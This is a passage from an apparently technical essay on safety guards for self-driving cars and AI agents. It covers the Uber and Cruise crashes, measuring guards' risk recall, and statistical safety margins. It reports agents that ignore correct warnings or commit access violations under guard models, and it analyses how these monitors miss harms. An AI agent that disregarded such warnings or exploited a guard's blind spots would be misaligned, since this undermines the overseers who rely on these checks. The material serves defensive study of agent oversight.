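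Even then the car did not brake at once, because Uber had programmed a one-second pause to avoid braking hard after false alarms. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and the human operator could take over. The system then planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to Uber, the new software would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That suggests Uber fixed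 the errors in this case, but it is weak evidence that the software would handle another unusual pedestrian, because the engineers already knew what had happened in this crash.

### The Cruise crash: a fallback based on the wrong picture

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

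Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Koopman (2024) combined their findings into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume the company's reports present the events as favourably as possible.

The model's errors began before the taxi hit the pedestrian. About 4.8 seconds before that impact, the taxi predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not consider that the two might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and braking then would have avoided contact. The taxi sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s).

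After a collision, the taxi was meant either to stay where it was or to pull over. According to Cruise's recall notice to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, this depended on who was involved, which part of the car had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. The front of the taxi had struck the pedestrian, but its collision-detection system classified the crash as a side impact. She was largely hidden from the lidars that supply this system, according to Exponent's explanation, quoted by the motoring site The Autopian. Just before impact, they could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. Exponent found that the taxi had also failed to detect where she was and was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

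The taxi began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. This was meant to bring it to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. It stopped again only because one of its wheels was slipping against the pedestrian's legs, and the software treated the slipping as a fault in the car's motion. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

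Pulling over can be a sensible fallback after a minor side impact, because a stationary car blocks traffic and may be hit again. Here it did harm because the software chose it using the same mistaken local model. The earlier proof requires an action to be safe in every state the system might be in, so if the local model had included both "hit from the side, with nobody underneath" and "pedestrian under the car" as possibilities, the guard would have rejected pulling over.

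The second possibility was worth including because the taxi had tracked a pedestrian nearby seconds earlier, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be under it. He thinks a short wait for remote assistance is justified, even if it holds up traffic.

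A builder should therefore list the assumptions behind each fallback as well as those behind ordinary approvals. The builder should also ask whether the guard will still have the information it needs when it uses the fallback, since a collision can put a person where the sensors cannot see them.

### Why a second check can miss the same pedestrian

If a separate component checks every action before the car carries it out but reads the same perception output, it does much less to prevent crashes like these than one might expect.

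If Uber's car had carried a flawless checker that applied the RSS following-distance rule, the checker would have approved driving on at the same speed 2.5 seconds before impact. The perception output at that moment contained a bicycle travelling along the left lane and nothing in the car's own lane, so the checker would have found nothing to keep a distance from.

The problem is worse when perception misses a pedestrian completely. The checker then receives the same input as it would if the road were empty, so it approves any action it would approve on an empty road, including one that hits the pedestrian.

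A builder therefore cannot multiply the failure rates of perception and the checker as if they were independent. If perception misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the two together miss at least one in 10,000, however good the checker's logic is.

How much a checker shares with the system it checks depends on where it gets its data. Perception usually works in stages, in which sensors produce raw data and software detects, tracks and classifies objects. A checker that uses data from an early stage avoids errors made in later ones. The Cruise taxi braked before the impact because it had detected occupied space ahead, although it was no longer consistently classifying what was there as a pedestrian. In the Uber crash, a checker that kept its own record of the woman's positions might have detected that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. Neither approach helps if no sensor has detected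 the person.

A builder can find these shared weaknesses by tracing each of the guard's inputs back to a physical sensor and marking every component that also supplies the agent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend diversity for guards that need AI to perceive their surroundings. Uber's car had a separate layer of protection, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during self-driving.

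### Recognising the type of error

A crash, a near miss or an unexpected fallback can reveal which assumption was false, but only if the builder has kept the right data. Fault logs are not enough. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise taxi. The builder should also keep the raw sensor data, the local model and the guard's predictions, all with matching timestamps. An investigator can then compare the raw data with the local model, and the predictions with what happened next. A single crash may show several of the errors below.

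| Type of error | Example | Sign in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object (local model) | The Cruise taxi did not track the pedestrian underneath it | Raw data show something that the local model does not contain, or a track ends although the object cannot have left |
| Wrong state (local model) | Uber's software alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | The local model contains the object, but its class, position or speed keeps changing implausibly or conflicts with another sensor |
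| Wrong parameter (domain model) | The guard assumes braking of 4 m/s², but the road allows only 3 m/s² | The starting state is right, but a measured quantity repeatedly differs from its predicted value in the same direction, or falls outside its assumed range |
| Missing mechanism (domain model) | Cruise's software did not consider a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian | The starting state is right, but none of the predicted outcomes resembles what happened, and no change to the model's constants would have produced it |

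## Testing a learned model as a predictor of harm

A builder can check each constant in the following-distance rule because engineers wrote the rule down. A learned model's assumptions are spread over millions or billions of numbers set during training and can't be checked one by one, so the builder has to find its errors by testing. The test should measure how well the model's predictions separate harmful actions from safe ones, since that is what the guard uses them for.

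### Accuracy and risk recall

Suppose a builder tests a model on 1,000 recorded actions, 50 of which led to harm. The model flags 20 of the harmful actions and 10 of the safe ones. It is right about 960 actions, so its accuracy is 96 per cent, but a guard that relied on it would approve 30 of the 50 harmful actions.

Two other measures are more informative. Risk recall is the share of harmful actions that the model flags, here 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. When it is low, the model gives many false-safe verdicts. Risk precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent. Low precision means many false alarms. A second model might flag 45 of the harmful actions and 100 of the safe ones. Its accuracy would be only 89.5 per cent, but a guard using it would let through 5 harmful actions instead of 30. Most guards would be safer with the second model, if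 the system can tolerate the extra false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common harm is. The first model flags about 1 per cent of safe actions. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful in use, 100,000 actions include 100 harmful ones, and the model flags 40 of those along with about 1,050 safe ones. Its precision drops below 4 per cent. A benchmark in which half the cases are harmful therefore makes precision look far better than it will be in use. Recall stays at 40 per cent as long as the harmful actions are of the same kinds as in the test.

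An estimate of recall rests only on the harmful cases, which are usually few. Even if the model had flagged all 50 harmful cases, its true miss rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The builder should also break recall down by type of harm, because a model that catches most harmful actions may still miss every one that deletes data.

### Recall at longer horizons

A guard that looks several steps ahead needs its recall measured at each step. Zhao and colleagues did this on recorded runs from two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office workflows that limit which tools, files and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench contains household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan.

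In one example from the paper, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version that contains private identifiers and then acknowledges that the job is done. Only the third action breaks a rule. When the agent proposes the first action, a correct model predicts "safe" for steps one and two, "risky" for step three and "safe" for step four. Recall at step three is the share of runs with a harmful third action in which the model predicted "risky" for that step.

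This is a demanding test because the model has to predict both what the agent will do and what will follow. It may miss the harm at step three because it wrongly predicts the effect of publishing, or because it fails to predict that the agent will publish at all. The figures also cover single steps, but a guard usually has to predict whether harm will occur at any point within its horizon, so a builder should measure that too.

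Zhao and colleagues tested seven prediction models, up to six steps ahead in the workflows and three in the household tasks. High accuracy often came with low recall, because most recorded actions were safe. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first step while accuracy stayed fairly stable. In some cases recall recovered at later steps, and one model trained to simulate agent environments kept a comparatively steady recall.

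Accuracy can mislead a builder choosing between methods. In one comparison, the language model Qwen3.5-27B predicted risk six steps ahead, either directly or by simulating each step in between. When it had the full rules for the task, simulation was more accurate, but direct prediction had higher recall.

### Latent shielding and the need for examples of harm

Guards that look ahead in a learned model predate today's software agents. Early shields needed a model written by engineers. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, which instead uses a model that the agent learns from its own experience.

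The agent learns to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and to predict how an action will change that state. Another network learns from past violations to label latent states as safe or unsafe. When the agent proposes an action, the shield simulates up to 20 short futures that begin with it, assuming the agent then behaves roughly as usual. If too many of these futures contain an unsafe state, the shield tries other actions until one passes. If none passes, it picks an action at random.

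In one test, an agent had to reach targets on a grid while avoiding unsafe squares. Latent shielding cut violations per episode from 2.25 to 0.30 on a fixed grid, and from 33.7 to 4.5 on grids that changed between episodes. Another agent, whose shield looked ahead in the simulation program itself, committed no violations on either type of grid. The violations that remained under latent shielding therefore roughly indicate how many result from using a learned model instead of the simulator, although latent shielding also checked only a sample of possible futures, which may have caused some of them.

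He and colleagues state that their shield does not guarantee safety in the real environment, and that its safety depends on how accurately the model captures that environment. Their agent also had to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like. It committed 1,262 violations while training on the fixed grid, compared with 2,306 for an agent without a shield. The agent shielded by the simulation program never entered an unsafe state, and its own learned model made visibly worse predictions. He and colleagues suggest that the model may have struggled to represent states the agent had never visited. This makes high recall harder to achieve, because the harms that matter most are often those with the fewest examples.

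### Predicting the consequences of a software agent's action

Suppose an agent cannot run a project because the computer has the wrong version of Python, so it changes the version the operating system uses. The project now works, but other programs that relied on the old version break. A guard that judges only the immediate effect would probably approve the change. *SafePred* uses this case to argue that guards should also predict delayed consequences.

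SafePred's world model is a general-purpose language model. It receives the contents of the screen, the task, the latest steps, the proposed action and a list of safety rules extracted from written policies. It then describes in words how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It makes this longer-term judgement in a single step, because step-by-step simulation tends to drift from reality. It also names any rules the action would break, and a fixed formula turns these into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and must revise its action and plan.

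*SafePred* reports that, with GPT-4o as the agent, the share of tasks completed or abandoned without breaking a rule rose from 87 to 99 per cent on one benchmark and from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent on another. The agent also completed more tasks. These figures measure the agent and guard together, so they are weak evidence about the world model's recall.

A separate test measured how accurately SafePred labelled individual steps. It reached 90.6 per cent accuracy and flagged 4.5 per cent of safe steps, but *SafePred* does not report recall. False alarms can explain at most 4.5 percentage points of the 9.4 per cent error rate, so at least 4.9 per cent of all steps were harmful ones that SafePred labelled safe. Recall would be about 47 per cent if one step in ten was harmful, and about 86 per cent if half were.

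There is even less evidence on delayed harm. *SafePred* selected 44 tasks with long-term risks, and without a guard the agent complied with the rules in 41 of them (93.2 per cent). The SafePred guard raised this to 100 per cent, but it had only three violations to prevent. The paper notes that existing benchmarks were designed mainly around immediate violations.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for agents that operate a phone. The guard first screens the user's instruction, then checks each action. Its model takes a screenshot and the proposed action, describes the screen that would follow, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. The guard ends the task if the label is "unsafe".

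The test of the guard covered 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. The paper reports weighted scores, from which the underlying rates can be calculated. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the guard reduced the share of high-risk tasks carried out from 46 to 16 per cent, but raised the share of low-risk tasks refused from 0 to 26 per cent.

Yu and colleagues also compared three versions of one language model, which makes it possible to see how predicting the next screen relates to recognising harm:

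| Version of the model | Correct answers about the next screen | Risk recall | Risk precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.2% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| Trained to predict screens | 71.4% | 51.0% | 71.2% |
| Trained to predict screens and recognise risk | 76.2% | 79.4% | 66.4% |

Training on screens alone made the model slightly better at predicting them and considerably worse at recognising harm. A builder who measured only screen prediction would have concluded that the model had improved. Even the best version missed 21 of the 102 unsafe runs and flagged about 41 of the 102 safe ones. The test was also easier than a guard's task, because the model saw each run in full before judging it.

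*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to latent shielding. A language model converts each step into numbers, and a small network keeps a running summary of all the steps so far. The network predicts how the proposed action will change that summary, and calculates one score for immediate harm and another for risk that is building up. During training, the target for the second score rises as the first harmful step approaches. The guard took about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took at least 7 seconds in the same tests.

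When Lin and colleagues left out the training on risk labels, the share of unsafe runs that DreamGuard caught on one benchmark fell from 77.2 to 64.1 per cent. The share it caught before the first harmful step fell from 34.8 to 9.8 per cent. False alarms also fell, so these drops are partly due to the model flagging fewer runs of any kind. Still, the result fits the finding for phone agents that a model trained to predict what comes next does not automatically learn which outcomes are harmful.

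They also ran SafePred on their four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught by DreamGuard | Safe runs flagged by DreamGuard | Unsafe runs caught by SafePred | Safe runs flagged by SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

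DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, though it was tested on separate runs. Lin and colleagues set its alarm thresholds using safe runs from SafetyDrift and kept them for the other three benchmarks. The false-alarm rate was eight times as high on AgentDojo, which suggests that a threshold chosen for one kind of work may be badly wrong for another.

SafePred's results look very different from those in its own paper, and on two benchmarks it flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a competing team ran the test, used different benchmarks, and measured how well SafePred catches unsafe runs rather than how well it helps an agent revise its actions. Even so, a compliance rate of 97.6 or 99 per cent does not imply equally high recall.

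### What happens when an agent receives the predictions

Zhao and colleagues tested whether predictions make agents safer by comparing three arrangements. In the first, the agent worked without an external prediction. In the second, it could choose to consult a world model and could ignore its predictions. In the third, a guard enforced the predictions and sent risky actions back for revision.

The table lists the scores for no prediction, optional prediction and enforced prediction, in that order. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and world model. Safety adherence measures how well the agent stayed within the workflow's limits, on a graded scale out of 100. Task completion is graded in the same way. Safe success is the percentage of household runs in which the agent completed the task and demonstrably passed the safety checks.

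| Agent | Workflows: safety adherence | Workflows: task completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

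Enforced checks improved safety adherence for all four agents in the workflows, though two of them completed noticeably less of their work. In the household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited, and GLM did worse. Optional predictions had no consistent effect on safety.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success was 5.5 points lower when the world model was available, but the agent never consulted it, so predictions can't have caused the drop. Either having the tool available changed the agent's behaviour, or scores vary by several points between sets of runs. In the workflows, Qwen scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 without predictions in three separate configurations, so a two-point change there is little evidence of an effect.

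The enforced checks were expensive. Users typically pay for language models by the token, a small piece of text. Enforcement raised average use per task from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens in the workflows, and from about 45,000 to 141,000 in the household tasks.

### Separating model error from ignored predictions

An agent can cause harm under such a guard because the model failed to predict the harm or because the agent did not act on a correct warning. These failures have different remedies, so a builder needs to know which one occurred. Either can occur when checks are optional. When checks are enforced, the agent cannot override a block, so if the guard admits a harmful action it has checked, the cause is the model's prediction, the safety rules the guard applied or the threshold.

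When consulting the world model was optional, agents did so in 25 to 47 per cent of workflow runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0 to 20 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the feedback under enforced checks to see whether its content mattered. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated or empty text, damaged its key words or reversed the whole prediction. In a further test, they replaced the prediction with an observed result. They ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where it could do no damage, and checked what happened. The results for Qwen in the workflows included these:

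| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains do not depend on the agent using valid predictions. Their result supports this only for the explanation, because the guard kept its original safe-or-risky judgement when unrelated text replaced the explanation. The result suggests that, for Qwen, being blocked mattered more than being told why. For Gemini, removing, replacing or damaging the explanation lowered both scores, so some agents appear to use it.

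When its predictions are reversed, the guard blocks most proposed actions, because most of them are safe. The agent then gets almost nothing done, so it breaks few rules. In this condition, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety adherence but 4.7 for task completion. A safety score is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how much work the agent did.

The sandbox test is more informative about model error because the guard can observe the immediate result instead of predicting it. If mistakes about immediate results were the main problem, safety should have improved for every agent. It rose from 72.2 with normal predictions to 82.4 for Gemini, but hardly changed for Qwen or GLM. Violations remained in all three cases.

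Those violations were not necessarily the agents' fault. The sandbox showed only one step, so an action could pass and still lead to a situation from which harm was likely, and the guard had no safe set to rule this out. The guard could also detect only the violations that its checks covered. The test therefore rules out one source of error for a single step, but leaves longer-term prediction and gaps in the safety rules as possible causes.

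The causes can combine in a single run. In one workflow, an agent prepared a compliance report and queried the world model about it. The model predicted no risk, the agent treated this as confirmation and filed the report, and the evaluator recorded an access violation. The agent had used the prediction exactly as given, but the prediction was wrong, and relying on it removed a chance to catch the error.

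In a household run with enforced checks, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle near a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the strip could not be switched off in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the model's output included the fact that the strip was still live but put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The guard approved the action, and the run failed its safety check. Here the agent had followed the advice, but the domain model was wrong about what could be switched off, and the second risk estimate was too low.

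To separate the causes in a new system, a builder can first measure the model's recall on recorded runs, regardless of how the agent responded, and then count how often the agent went ahead despite a correct warning. A better model will reduce the misses, but reducing the number of ignored warnings requires enforced blocking or an agent that makes better use of warnings.

### Training a guard on outcomes

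The guards described so far learn about harm mainly from labels that people or language models attached to actions, or from written rules. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, instead train a guard on the outcomes of actions, such as collisions or overspent budgets. They also want the guard to propose a safe alternative, because refusing to act can itself be dangerous, as when a car approaching an obstacle at speed needs to steer.

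Their method begins with a margin function, which measures how far the system is from failure. For example, a shopping agent might have to keep at least £500 in the user's account. If the account holds £900, the margin is £400. The agent proposes a non-refundable purchase of £200, which would reduce the margin to £200. But rent of £300 is due next week, and paying it would then bring the balance down to £400, £100 below the limit. The value of an action is the smallest margin the system will reach if the agent does its best to keep the margin high from then on. For the purchase, this is −£100. Without the purchase, the smallest margin is £100.

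The guard allows actions with a positive value and replaces any other action with the one it estimates to have the highest value. It learns these values, and thus an approximation of the safe set, through reinforcement learning in a simulation, where it tries actions and observes the margins that follow. Pandya and colleagues trained such guards for simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. They report that the guards predicted danger more accurately than guards trained on stand-ins for harm, such as text labels, and did better on both safety and task performance than guards that only flag and block.

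This training addresses part of Zou's objection that a model can predict collisions from whatever tends to accompany them. A guard that tries different actions in the same situation can learn what each one changes, but only in the simulation. If the simulated shop never adds a delivery charge, the guard will approve purchases that go over budget once the real shop adds one.

The guard also has to infer the state of the world from text. Pandya and colleagues simplify their mathematics by treating each internal representation as a single state of the world, whereas the earlier proof requires every matching state to be safe.

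A builder should therefore also test an outcome-trained guard for recall, using outcomes that did not come from its training simulation. Simulated driving is a convenient place to start, because Pandya and colleagues could compare the guard with the safest possible behaviour there. Nobody knows the safest possible behaviour for a real shop or road, so the builder has to collect the harmful cases some other way.

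## Bounding the model's error and adding a margin

A builder who can put an upper bound on the error in a model's predictions can make the guard stricter by adding a margin wide enough to cover an error of that size. Every method of finding such a bound depends on assumptions, and if one of them is false, the margin may be too narrow.

### Parameters with a known range

The simplest case is a constant that engineers know only approximately. If brake tests show that a car can brake at somewhere between 3 and 4 m/s², depending on the road, the guard has to assume 3 m/s². In the RSS example of two cars travelling at 20 m/s, this increases the required gap from 40.4 to 58.8 metres, or by 46 per cent. The extra 18.4 metres is unnecessary on a road where the car can brake at 4 m/s², but the guard has no information about which road the car is on.

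When several constants are uncertain, the guard should put all their worst values into the formula together. The earlier table of false assumptions changed one value in each row. If all five are wrong at once, the car needs a gap of 98.4 metres. Working out the five increases separately and adding them to 40.4 metres gives only 93.6 metres. This is too short because a car that accelerates harder and for longer reaches a higher speed, and weak brakes then need even more distance to stop it.

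The worst value can lie inside a range rather than at either end. A pedestrian who crosses slowly may still be near the kerb when the car passes, and one who crosses quickly may already have reached the other side, but someone walking at a speed in between gets hit. A guard that checked only the slowest and fastest speeds would let the car drive on. A guard has to check the whole range, or use a calculation that covers it.

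### Probabilities estimated from counts

Engineers can't measure the probability of a gust directly, but they can estimate it by counting how often a gust pushes a drone off course. The table shows invented data for 10,000 flights north from the same kind of cell.

| Outcome | Times observed | Estimate | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a building | 100 | 1% | 0–2.55% | 2.55% |
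| Drifts into a narrow gap | 1,000 | 10% | 8.45–11.55% | 10% |
| Reaches a free cell | 8,900 | 89% | 87.45–90.55% | 87.45% |

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed share is likely to lie from the true probability. Each interval extends √(ln(6 / 0.05) / (2 × 10,000)), or 1.55 percentage points, on either side of the estimate. The 6 comes from three outcomes with two directions of error each, and 0.05 is the allowed chance that at least one of the three intervals is wrong.

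Let the guard's threshold be 3 per cent, and assume that a drone in the gap has a 5 per cent risk of a later collision and a drone in the free cell has none. Using the estimates alone, the guard computes a risk of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 per cent and approves the flight. To find the worst case instead, it distributes the probability as harmfully as the intervals permit:

1. It gives each outcome its lowest probability: 0, 8.45 and 87.45 per cent. That leaves 4.1 per cent to distribute.
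2. It gives as much as possible to the most dangerous outcome. The collision takes 2.55 per cent, its upper limit, which leaves 1.55.
3. It gives the rest to the next most dangerous outcome, which brings the gap to 10 per cent.

The risk is now 2.55 + 0.5 = 3.05 per cent, so the guard blocks the flight. For a longer horizon, the guard starts with the last step and works backwards, repeating this calculation for every state and action. The 5 per cent risk in the gap would come from such a calculation.

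More data narrows the intervals. With 40,000 flights and the same proportions, the worst-case risk falls to 2.3 per cent, and the guard approves. A better statistical method can also narrow the intervals enough for approval. An exact binomial interval, unlike Hoeffding's inequality, takes into account that counts of rare events vary less than counts of common ones. For the original 10,000 flights, it would put the upper limit for a collision at about 1.3 per cent and the worst-case risk at about 1.8 per cent.

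All these intervals assume that the flights were independent and that the wind has not changed since. Ten thousand flights in one calm week are weak evidence about flights in a stormy one. Each interval's confidence level also applies to only one action in one kind of cell. If a model has 1,000 such combinations and each interval has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, about 50 could be wrong. Making each interval only 56 per cent wider is enough to keep the chance that any of them is wrong at 5 per cent.

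Bounding the error of a complete model can take far more data. In their 2023 paper on approximate model-based shielding, Goodall and Belardinelli give a number of trials that is always enough. For a model with *S* states and *A* actions, the total variation in a given state is at most α with probability 1 − δ if the agent has tried each relevant action there at least (*S*² / α²) × ln(2*AS* / δ) times. With 100 states, four actions, an α of 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 97 billion trials of each action in each state. If an engineer can show that only three cells can follow any given cell, the same reasoning applies to three outcomes instead of 100, which reduces the number more than a thousandfold.

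The theorem also exempts actions that the agent hardly ever chooses. Its bound therefore applies to the agent's current behaviour, and may fail if further training leads the agent to prefer an exempt action.

Counts cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. If none of 10,000 flights hit a building, the true probability of a hit could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating such probabilities by assuming a conservative model, which includes every transition that can occur. Under that assumption, their shield never breaks the safety rule if it starts in a state its fallback controller can handle. However, someone has to supply the complete list of transitions.

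### Gaussian processes: a margin that depends on the data

Counting works when a system has a manageable number of separate states. For continuous quantities such as speed and angle, a guard can use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that learns a smooth relationship from examples. For each new input, it predicts a bell curve of possible outputs, with a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near inputs with many examples and grows further away, so the guard can require a larger margin where the model has less data.

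Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, built a shield on this idea. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a safe region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. The shield learns from experience how the system moves. When the agent proposes an action, the shield proceeds as follows:

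1. It predicts the state that will follow the action.
2. It predicts the next states on the assumption that the backup controller then takes over.
3. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid whose size depends on the standard deviation.
4. It approves the action if every ellipsoid avoids the harmful states and the last one lies wholly inside the backup controller's region. Otherwise the backup controller acts at once.

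The system can therefore still recover after an approved action. If the next proposed action fails the check, the backup controller can carry out the recovery that the shield verified when it approved the previous one.

In most of their experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli allowed a failure probability of one in 100,000 per step, which corresponds to a margin of 4.26 standard deviations. If the predicted position is 1 metre from an obstacle, a standard deviation of 0.2 metres gives a margin of 0.85 metres and the action passes, while a standard deviation of 0.3 metres gives a margin of 1.28 metres and the action fails.

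A builder who reuses this formula should account for the number of checks. If the errors follow a bell curve, a margin of 4.26 standard deviations limits the chance of crossing one straight boundary at one predicted step to one in 100,000. With four boundaries and 20 predicted steps, the total chance could be up to 80 times as high. Bringing it back to one in 100,000 would take a margin of about 5.2 standard deviations, which is only about a fifth larger.

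The shield obtains its margins by direct calculation. By a formula that Goodall and Belardinelli cite, ruling out a risk of one in 100,000 by sampling would take about 460,000 simulated futures for each check, at 99 per cent confidence. (They print 46,000, but the formula gives ten times that.)

They tested the shield on ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and steering around obstacles, with five training runs for each. At the end of training, the measured probability of safety was 1.000 in every task, while the theoretical lower bounds ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. Two methods that only penalise violations during learning did worse. One scored between 0.90 and 1.000, and the other scored zero in four tasks. Two earlier shields also reached 1.000 in every task, but they used the exact equations of motion and were tested without noise or disturbances.

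The shield let some violations through early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data, which limits what a builder can conclude from the perfect scores. The guarantee begins only once the model's error estimates are reliable, and the builder has to decide when that is.

In the largest task, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward, the shield overrode the agent at every step, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright. Because the backup controller chose every action, this result is evidence for the controller but provides little evidence about how well the Gaussian-process margin separates safe from unsafe actions. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of its verified region, and that finding a large enough region remains an open problem for complex systems.

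The bound depends on several conditions. The backup controller must keep the system inside its region, and the system must start there. Disturbances must stay within known limits. Small changes in the state or the action must not cause arbitrarily large changes in what follows. The difference between the real and predicted next states must stay within a known multiple of the predicted spread, except with a small probability that the builder adds to the risk.

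Finally, the predictions must follow a bell curve closely enough that any departure from it makes no difference. Goodall and Belardinelli checked this and found that it broadly held in most of their environments. This matters a great deal when the permitted risk is very small. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, a margin of 4.26 standard deviations guarantees only that the chance of crossing a boundary is below about one in 19.

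### Approximate model-based shielding

A Gaussian process suits systems with a few measured quantities, but many agents work from camera images. Goodall and Belardinelli developed approximate model-based shielding for such agents in 2023 and 2024. Like the latent shielding of 2021, it estimates risk by sampling futures from a learned world model. If the risk is too high, a second policy, trained to avoid violations, replaces the agent's action with its own.

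The first version appears in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023). The paper's proof assumes a perfect model and covers only the sampling error. To estimate a risk to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the guard needs at least ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²) sampled futures. For an error of 5 percentage points and 99 per cent confidence, that is 1,060 futures.

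The guard adds a margin for this error by lowering its risk threshold. If the designer permits a risk of 10 per cent and the estimate may be off by 5 percentage points, the guard approves only actions with an estimated risk of at most 5 per cent. It may then block an action with a real risk of 6 per cent, which the designer would have accepted. Raising the threshold to 15 per cent would prevent such false alarms, but might let through actions with a real risk of up to 20 per cent.

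Later versions extended the proof to learned models. They guarantee that, if the model's error in every state does not exceed a stated limit, the estimated risk is within ε of the real risk with probability at least 1 − δ. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) express the error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and set the limit at ε² / (2*n*²), where *n* is the horizon.

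For an ε of 0.05 and a horizon of 20 steps, the limit is about three millionths. This keeps the total variation at each step to at most 0.00125, which adds up to at most 2.5 percentage points over the horizon by the *H* × *e* bound. That leaves 2.5 points for the sampling error, so the guard needs about 4,240 futures, four times as many as before. Sampling more futures does not reduce the model's error.

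The method does not establish that the model meets this condition. Goodall and Belardinelli note that it may hold only once the agent has explored the entire state space sufficiently. Training reduces the divergence, because the world model learns by reducing the difference between what it predicts and what it infers after seeing the next image, but only on average over the states the agent visits. When the guard intervenes, the system also stays safe only if the replacement policy has finished learning how to keep it safe.

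In three simulated tasks where a robot drives past hazards to a goal, shielded agents committed 41 to 63 per cent fewer violations during training than an agent that used the same kind of world model but only penalised violations, though they also earned less reward. Every shielded agent still averaged more than 9,000 violations. These violations do not contradict the theorem, because nobody had shown that the models met its condition, least of all early in training.

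### When a learned model predicts safety in unfamiliar states

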